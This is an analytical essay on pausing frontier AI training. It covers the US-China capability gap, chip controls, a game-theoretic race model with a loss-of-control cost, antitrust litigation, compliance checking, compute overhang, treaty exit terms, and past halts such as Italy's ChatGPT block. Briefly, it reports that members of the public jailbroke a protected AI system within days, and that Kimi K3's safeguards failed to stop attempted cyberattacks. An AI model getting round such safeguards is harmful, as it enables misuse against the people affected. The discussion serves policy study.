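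Neither the US nor the Chinese government is offering to stop, so rivals would almost certainly continue through a unilateral pause that began soon. It is much less clear whether they would continue under a joint pause, because neither government has proposed one to the other.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the American lead differ because analysts measure different abilities. Epoch AI's index tracks overall capability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave an overall judgement in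 the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), examines Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026.

| Estimate | What it compares | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall capability since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
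| CAISI (Digital Watch) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| McGuire (Council on Foreign Relations) | Chinese models overall, July 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| AISI | Leading open-weight models, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

The smallest figure is probably the least useful here, because more than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 does well. It did much worse in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). When tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The best models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated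 attack on a company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

Some reports give the performance gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that it fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3% in October. These figures suggest that Chinese models have become good substitutes on those tests, but they don't show how long a pause China would need to catch up, because a few percentage points near the top of a test can represent many months of work.

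It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind on hacking skills through most of 2025, so they have since gained ground. But Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the Chinese lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

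The important figure for a pause is how long Chinese developers would need to match today's best American model. How long ago American models were at China's present level can be a poor guide, because the two countries may progress at different speeds. Scaling01 estimated both figures for the summer of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, but on the trend for Chinese models, none would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, until March 2027. That is 11 months after the announcement, with a range of roughly 9 to 14. On its own trend, Moonshot would catch up in December 2026. On either trend, if every American company had stopped improving its models in April, a six-month freeze would have ended with the United States still ahead.

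### Whether they could catch up during a pause

American products would still improve somewhat during a halt to pretraining. In the earlier worked example, a six-month halt left them three months behind where they would otherwise have been. If Chinese developers kept improving at the normal American rate, a seven-month lead would shrink to four months. In the two-year example, the American shortfall begins in month four, reaches three months by month ten and then grows by 0.8 months a month. A seven-month lead would therefore disappear about 15 months into the halt, and a four-month lead after about 11.

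Chinese developers might not keep up that rate, because they are short of chips. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only one site in each country, but Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the overall American advantage in compute at about tenfold.

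Chinese companies have found ways to get more out of limited computing power. Kyle Chan told a House committee that they run models with less precise numbers, which saves computation but loses some quality. American officials say the companies also use chips that American rules were meant to keep from them. The White House said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports a similar allegation about DeepSeek V4 and smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek has designed V4 to run on Huawei's chips once trained, so China may stop depending on American hardware for serving customers sooner than for training.

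Chip controls would therefore affect how much of its lead the United States lost during a pause. If Washington loosened them, Chinese developers could catch up faster. Trump has already approved exports of Nvidia's H200, an older chip, but Beijing had not cleared its import when Egypt Independent covered the shortage. American cloud companies might also want to rent idle training capacity to foreign developers, which a moratorium would have to forbid.

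The White House and the leading American laboratories accuse Chinese companies of massive-scale distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers. The Chinese model Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask. In *America First*, mtslive concludes that if Chinese progress depends on American models, an American slowdown might slow both countries without a treaty.

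This argument gives more reason to doubt that Chinese developers would overtake American ones than to doubt that they would catch up. American models released before a pause would still be available to copy, so distillation could help Chinese developers reach the paused frontier, but it would help them much less in going beyond it. McGuire says that distillation replaces only part of the training process, and mtslive notes that Chinese laboratories have invented techniques that American ones now use. Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how much of their progress comes from copying, and mtslive calls the argument speculation. Still, it gives some reason to expect Chinese progress to slow once the American lead was gone.

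### Whether customers would switch

American products would stay on sale during a training pause, so customers would have reason to switch only if a rival's product became better, or was already good enough and cheaper. Switching to an open-weight model is easy because a company can run one on rented chips without signing a contract with its developer. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development* reports that the licences for leading Chinese models now put almost no limits on commercial use.

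Price is one attraction of China's open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes them as drastically cheaper to use than American models. But Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for Kimi K3, more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagships. Kimi K3 also needs data-centre chips, and American firms make almost all of them. If American customers turned to Kimi K3 during a pause, much of their money could still go to American cloud and chip companies.

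Chinese developers have so far earned little compared with American ones. Z.ai, which made one of the best open-weight models of 2026, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. That was less than 1% of OpenAI's. Z.ai's models are more widely used than its revenue implies, because anyone can download them without paying the company. Still, the low revenue suggests that Z.ai did not take many paying customers from the American leaders with models that were cheaper but several months behind.

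This could change once the lead was gone. Customers outside the United States would probably switch first, since Washington could protect its own market. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, said in July that the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. A moratorium with such a ban would slow deployment in the United States more than a moratorium alone, because American customers could not get newer models from abroad.

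A fixed six-month American pause would therefore probably move few customers to Chinese products, but a two-year halt could move many. A company that paused alone could lose customers to its American rivals much sooner.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

People who argue that rivals would carry on regardless usually assume that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues tested this assumption with a mathematical model of a race to superintelligence, in which two states, a leader and a laggard, must each either race or pause. In the model, a state that pauses still develops the technology, but slowly enough to remove all risk of losing control. A state that races develops it faster, but has a 15% chance of losing control of its system if it wins.

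Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage: at W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a cost C, however far ahead either was. Let s be the chance that a winner keeps control, which is 0.85 for a state that raced and 1 for one that paused. State i's expected payoff against state j is then:

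P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(j wins) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

Racing pays partly because it improves the odds. With the model's uncertainty parameter σ at 0.1, a state that races against an equally capable rival that has paused raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A state will give up this advantage only if C is large enough. Let q be its chance of losing when both states make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, with s = 0.85. It should join a rival's pause if:

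C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

It should pause even while the rival races if:

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Each figure is the lowest C at which pausing is better.

| Decision | Equal states | Leader has an 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Leader joins the laggard's pause | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| Laggard joins the leader's pause | 1.6 | 3.1 |
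| Leader pauses while the laggard races | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| Laggard pauses while the leader races | 8.9 | 14.8 |

When two states are equal, racing is the only stable outcome if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do what the other does, so a joint pause can last if they trust each other, but so can a race. Above 8.9, each pauses regardless of what it expects the other to do. When one state is well ahead and C is between 2.9 and 3.1, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Above 3.1, both pause.

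In the model, equal states pause regardless once C exceeds 8.9. A government that thought losing control of superintelligence could kill everyone would surely put C above 10, so the objection that pausing is always against a country's interest is wrong within the model. Greater uncertainty about the race also favours pausing. Doubling σ lowers the threshold to 2.2.

It is harder to tell whether governments believe C is that high. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing opinion polls, expert statements and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Trump's position in 2026 is evidence against this. They acknowledge that their model has only two states, which decide only once, and that it leaves out domestic politics. They expect a joint pause to be harder to sustain with more countries. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, so they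 had some stake in the conclusion, but the derivation is easy to check and holds up.

The model is about superintelligence, and it gives much weaker support for a moratorium on current frontier AI systems. If the worst likely accident with the next system is serious but recoverable, C may be well below 1.6, in which case a state that cared only about its own position would keep racing.

### Agreements between companies

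Companies face a similar problem, and competition law makes it harder for them to solve. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

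The complaint, which contains no leaked documents, describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

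Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They argue that a collective slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable. That is plausible for customers waiting for better models, but public support for a slower pace does not amount to an agreement to limit development.

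The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted their sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But sharing safety research is much easier to defend than agreeing on when to release products. A moratorium imposed by law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would not need an agreement with their competitors.

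Without such a law, Anthropic concluded that it could not promise to stop alone. When it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors went ahead. Amodei had made a similar argument in an essay shortly before. In his response, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz criticises Amodei for saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless and for affirming his commitment to racing.

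In November, the Center for AI Safety cited the dropped commitment when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark, according to The Next Web, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

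A company that stopped alone might lose its customers without slowing the field much. But a promise to pause matters most when it is hardest to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition was intensifying. When each side wants to do what the other does, a credible promise could also have made it easier for others to stop. Anthropic's later six-week delay is a weaker signal, because the company chose its length and can end it at any time.

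### How to check compliance

An agreement to pause would need a way to catch cheats. Chips are the most practical place to start, because frontier pretraining needs so many of them and few companies can make the best ones. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres and examine how their owners use them, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues proposes. If the White House is right about Kimi K3 and the chips in Thailand, inspectors would also have to check countries that had not joined.

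Post-training is harder to police, since it takes less computation and can look much like ordinary use of a model. Amodei proposes permanently placing outside evaluators in frontier companies, with employee-like access. They could examine training methods as well as finished models, and report any broken commitments. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but evaluators at these two companies can't see what Chinese laboratories are doing.

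Rivals have accepted intrusive inspection before. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. Missiles are easier to recognise than a forbidden training run, so an AI agreement would probably need both chip inspections and people inside the laboratories. It would not have to catch every small violation, provided it could detect a run in progress that was large enough to change who was ahead.

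### Why a partial pause could be worse than none

A pause that covers only some developers could leave the least careful ones in the lead. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Anyone can download the model, so users can also remove its safeguards. If a pause moved customers from closely monitored services to models like Kimi K3, it could increase the risk of misuse even while it reduced frontier training.

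A partial pause also uses up the leading country's head start. A country that is seven months ahead can later spend several months on safety work without falling behind. If it pauses early and alone, it may have no time to spare when its models become more dangerous. This is a good reason to save a unilateral pause for when it would be most useful, though that time is hard to predict.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, losing the lead can make a joint pause either harder or easier to reach. If C is 5, a joint pause is the only stable outcome when the leader has an 80% chance of winning, but a race is also stable between equals. If C is 2, the same lead guarantees a race because the laggard will not stop, while equals could pause together if they trusted each other.

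Most advocates of a pause want it to include rivals too. The 2023 letter called for all key actors to stop. Pause AI, a campaign group that Astral Codex Ten calls the most extreme in this debate, asks mainly for an international treaty that China would also sign. The argument that rivals would carry on is much weaker against such a treaty than against a halt by one country, though it is a good reason to doubt that governments will agree to a treaty soon.

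## What happens when a pause ends

In the worked example, a six-month halt to pretraining left customers three months behind, and progress then returned to its normal speed. In practice, developers might progress faster than normal for a while after the halt. During it, they could keep buying chips and looking for better training methods, then use both as soon as the law allowed. If they accumulated enough chips and improvements, later products would appear on their original dates, and only those due in the first year or so would be late.

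### What builds up during a pause

Effective compute is the physical computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A developer with twice as many chips, and methods that need a third of the computation for the same result, has six times the effective compute. A compute overhang is the stock of chips and methods that accumulates during a pause and is ready for use when it ends.

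Suppose physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the rate that Scher and colleagues use. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, or about 3.5-fold in six months. If a six-month pause forbids only training runs, a developer can begin its next run with about 3.5 times the effective compute of its last one. It would have had the same effective compute by then without the pause, so that run puts it back on trend.

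If companies also stop buying chips, only their methods improve, and the jump is about 1.7-fold. They then have half the chips they would otherwise have, which sets them back 3.3 months of normal growth. That delay remains unless chipmakers later deliver faster than they would have without the pause.

More generally, let P be the length of the pause in months, and let c and a be the yearly growth factors for compute and efficiency. Let u and v be the shares of normal growth in each that continue during the pause. The delay that remains after developers have used everything they stored up is:

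P × [(1 − u) ln c + (1 − v) ln a] / (ln c + ln a)

A pause causes no lasting delay if chip supply and training methods keep advancing at their normal rate, but the delay is as long as the pause if neither advances. The draft treaty comes closest to the second case because it would restrict research on training methods and allow limits on chip production, so it could permanently delay later products.

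Even a full recovery would take time to reach customers. If a developer began a three-month pretraining run the day a six-month pause ended, the run would finish in month 9. With a four-month release lag, the model would go on sale in month 13. Customers would stay three months behind from month 10 until month 13, when one unusually large improvement could close the gap.

### Today's growth rates

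Those growth rates are probably out of date. Epoch AI put recent growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year, though the compute in the largest training runs may grow at a different rate. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, so efficiency may be improving much faster than threefold a year.

If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of capability, doubling the pace of capability gains means that effective compute grows 144-fold a year instead of 12-fold. If chips still supply a factor of four, everything else must supply a factor of 36. The table gives the results for a six-month pause.

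| Yearly growth in compute and efficiency | Jump if chip purchases continue | Jump if they stop | Lasting delay if they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× and 3× | 3.5× | 1.7× | 3.3 months |
| 2.6× and 3× | 2.8× | 1.7× | 2.8 months |
| 4× and 36× | 12× | 6× | 1.7 months |
| 2.6× and 23× | 7.8× | 4.8× | 1.4 months |

Faster research makes the jump larger and the lasting delay shorter, because chips then account for less of the progress. The 36-fold figure is very uncertain because METR's estimates of the speed-up varied widely. With a speed-up of 1.4, METR's figure when other laboratories are included, the lasting delay in the fourfold case would be 2.4 months. Some of the extra progress probably came from post-training, which could continue during a halt to pretraining, so less would build up for the jump afterwards.

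Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A six-month pause that froze the time horizon at 27 hours would leave it at less than a third of the 86 hours that the trend implies.

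Multiplying all these accelerations together would be a mistake. The doublings nostalgebraist describes happened at different companies, so the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before.

### How fast developers could catch up

The calculation assumes that a developer can go straight to a much larger training run. In practice, the developer would first need trial runs to check that its new methods work at that size. It might also need more data, and might have to bring back staff who had moved to other projects during the pause.

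Some methods are also hard to evaluate on small runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by 4 in a run of 10^25. Under a low cap, researchers might discard such a technique. Davidson guesses that this problem would slow research only slightly if computing power merely stopped growing. But the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is far below today's largest runs, so it could hide more of these gains.

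AI systems that do research could speed up the recovery. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, whose argument is summarised in METR's collection of research *Notes*, infers from this figure that coding agents alone make the company's researchers more than twice as productive, under standard economic assumptions. A ban on training runs would let those agents keep working on better methods.

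A halt to training would limit how much AI could speed up research. Normally a better model does more research, which helps produce a still better model. During a halt, existing models could still help with research, but researchers could not pretrain the next model. AI assistance would therefore increase the improvements stored up during the pause, but it would not accelerate as much as in an unrestricted race.

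How much research can achieve without more computing power is still unclear. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that Anthropic's acceleration is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments would eventually hold progress back. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

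### OpenAI's stall and recovery

OpenAI's recent history is the closest thing to a test of catch-up. In November 2026 the company published the log-perplexity of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity is the logarithm of the perplexity score that OpenAI wants to use for shared limits, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

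Before the acceleration, pretraining had barely advanced. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. He concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

The pseudonymous writer gw thinks the later leap was largely catch-up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw recalls that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that Greg Brockman described a model nicknamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. A very large run usually takes three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and then use spare computing power for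 a few progressively larger runs, which may have overlapped.

If this is right, two years of stalled pretraining did not hold OpenAI back for long once it could use what had built up. Companies might recover as quickly after a moratorium. But OpenAI was free to run large experiments throughout, and it spent much of that time trying and failing to scale up. A company that had been banned from running such experiments could repeat some of those failures once the ban ended.

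It is also unclear from the data whether OpenAI fully caught up. Six months of improvement at the new rate equals about three and a half years at the old rate, but the stall made the old rate unusually low. AI assistance with research could also explain part of the leap. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that its test sample was small.

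### Whether the jump would be dangerous

Faster catch-up is good for customers, but it is also the basis for one of the main safety arguments against a pause. In a 2023 debate described in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that if hardware keeps improving while training stops, a pause replaces gradual progress with a sudden jump. Gradual progress lets developers find the faults in one model before they build a much stronger one. Belrose also expected that, as other countries caught up, political pressure would make it hard to lift a pause in stages.

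The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. According to Transformer, each GPT generation before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than the last. A 3.5-fold jump after six months is small by that standard, and even the 12-fold jump at the faster growth rate is well within what developers have handled before. At 12-fold a year, however, a two-year pause would lead to a 144-fold jump and a five-year pause to one of about 250,000-fold. The real figures would be lower, because companies would have less reason to buy training chips during a pause. Belrose's objection is therefore serious for a long pause that does not restrict hardware or research, but weak for a six-month one.

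One answer is to restrict chips and methods too, as the draft treaty does. This makes the jump at the end of the pause smaller but the delay to later products more permanent. Avoiding both is difficult because the same chips and methods that would bring products back on schedule would also produce the jump.

OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity would have this problem as well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to the proposal by publishing Anthropic's pretraining curve, but warned that such limits have drawbacks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, explains that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods, or rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

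Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the limit but want to restrict research on pretraining methods alongside it. They worry that unused improvements could leak to other developers, or that one company could break the limit and advance very quickly. They also make a good point that overhang isn't a decisive objection, since it makes a pause harmful on balance only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. A six-month pause followed by a fast three-month recovery still gives people more time to prepare during most of that period.

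Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving chips from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. In one illustration, customers' share of the chips rises from 19% to 51%. When such a cap ended, companies could move the chips back to research at once. Customers used to cheap, plentiful inference might then face higher prices or tighter limits just as development sped up.

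Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the restrictions gradually. In the worked example, if progress ran at one and a half times its normal speed after the pause, customers would need six months to make up the three months they had lost. At twice the normal speed, they would need three. Regulators could choose the slower recovery to allow more testing between models, but products would stay behind schedule for longer.

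In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it makes more sense to adjust the speed of development to how well institutions are coping than to stop it. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. Adjusting the speed would avoid a single restart, but a slower pace still builds up an overhang if chips and methods keep improving at their old rates.

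### Deciding when to lift the limits

To plan their next products, companies would need to know when a pause was likely to end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares possible conditions for relaxing an international cap on training compute. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, and that the cap rises in steps. The table gives his ratings on three of his criteria.

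| Condition for raising the cap | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves national sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
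| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

A fixed end date is the easiest condition for businesses to plan around, but it encourages overhang because developers who expect the limits to expire can use the final months to prepare their largest runs. A safety condition ties the end of the pause more closely to the danger, but it gives developers an incentive to satisfy its wording without solving the problem.

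Finke gives an example of how hard it would be to write a test for when to end a pause. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make one protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that had ended a pause because of the first result would have acted too early.

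He recommends a compromise, a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI systems beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the member states could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

A country could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because he wants members to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement starts building one. With the three-month training run and four-month release lag used earlier, the first new model would reach customers about 11 months after a country gave notice, unless its companies broke the rules by starting early.

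None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed includes a provision for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set rules for countries that want to leave. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, for example, had a 15-year term, an optional five-year extension and a six-month notice period. The United States used such a withdrawal clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea invoked one when it announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. An AI company would therefore have to plan for both a sudden and an orderly end to the limits.

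### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, worried that a temporary pause could become permanent. He pointed to the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, restrictions on genetic engineering, and nuclear regulation that became so strict that hardly anyone built plants for decades. He thought an indefinite AI pause would either collapse, releasing everything that had built up during it, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to survive.

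The risk is greater when a pause lasts until somebody proves that AI is safe. Scher and colleagues want restrictions to stay until alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and broadly agree that their methods work, among other conditions. They accept that this could take decades. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. Given their view of the risks, a long halt is the purpose of the policy, but it could have the same effect as a permanent ban on a company waiting to sell a better model.

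David Manheim, who also took part in the debate, doubted that governments would keep a policy indefinitely once they agreed it was no longer relevant. Astral Codex Ten also expects any pause to be temporary, because chips and methods would eventually improve enough for people to train dangerous models on ordinary computers. It estimates that even drastic limits on computing power could delay transformative AI only from about 2040 to 2070. It finds the political argument less reassuring, since people a century ago would have been surprised that California could effectively stop home building.

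A cap on compute also becomes less effective over time if nobody restricts research. If training efficiency tripled each year, then in about five and a half years a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of Grok-3's size using today's methods. If efficiency grew 36-fold each year, it would take less than two years, although researchers would struggle to keep up that pace without large experiments. A single discovery can shorten this time further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

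A fixed compute cap could therefore stay in force for decades without freezing AI products for that long. To keep products frozen, governments would have to keep lowering the cap or suppress research into better methods.

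## What past halts did to commercial use

No government has stopped frontier AI training, so nobody can check these estimates of delay and recovery against a real moratorium. But regulators, companies and scientists have halted narrower activities in AI and genetic engineering.

| Halt | What stopped | Length | What happened to products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Certain experiments, worldwide | 7 months | None existed yet; the first drug reached the market after 1982 approval |
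| EU crop approvals, 1998–2004 | Approval of new genetically modified crops | About 5½ years | Approved crops stayed legal; new ones could not enter |
| Italy, 2023 | ChatGPT in one country | About 4 weeks | Lost at once, then restored |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Two models, worldwide | Just under 3 weeks | Lost at once, then restored |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | 2 weeks | Existing products kept running |
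| OpenAI, September–October 2026 | Training, testing and some internal use of its newest models | 4 weeks | Existing products kept running |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Start of its next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks | Too early to know |

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Italians regained access in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. The dispute was about privacy, but the block let economists observe what happens when a popular AI product becomes unavailable in one country and stays available in neighbouring ones.

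Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared four working days before the block with four after it, in Italy and in three countries that had no block (Austria, France and Spain). Their method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as:

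(Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. The table gives some of the estimates. An "issue" is a bug or task that someone has listed for a project.

| Chance that a user did this on a given day | Users | Average | Effect of the block, in percentage points |
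|---|---|---|---|
| Produced any output | All | 23.1% | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Produced any output | Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 (weakly significant) |
| Produced any output | Experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Closed an issue | All | 1.4% | −0.45 (significant) |
| Closed an issue | Experienced | 2.0% | −0.8 (weakly significant) |

Without ChatGPT, Italian programmers as a group did not become measurably less productive. The 95% confidence interval for any output runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%, relative to the average, so a large drop is unlikely. They did close about a third fewer issues, a fairly routine task. Less experienced users did slightly better, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's faulty answers because they could not tell they were wrong, but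 acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have distracted them.

In the first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported a more dramatic result, with output falling by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovering. That figure covered only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of releasing something on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. The other three measures of activity showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces this version and covers more than four times as many users, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to the effect of losing an AI product.

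Many Italians also got around the block. Use of the anonymity network Tor jumped, as did Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The study therefore measures the effect of losing one convenient tool when substitutes were easy to get.

The study also covers just four days in 2023, when chatbots often got programming questions wrong. Blocking every AI coding tool from the leading AI companies today would surely do much more damage.

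Investors seem to have reacted more strongly than programmers. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared Italian firms with similar firms elsewhere in Europe during the ban, looking at share prices, analysts' forecasts and trading costs. A summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, published under the same title, reports that the Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%. Smaller and newer firms suffered most.

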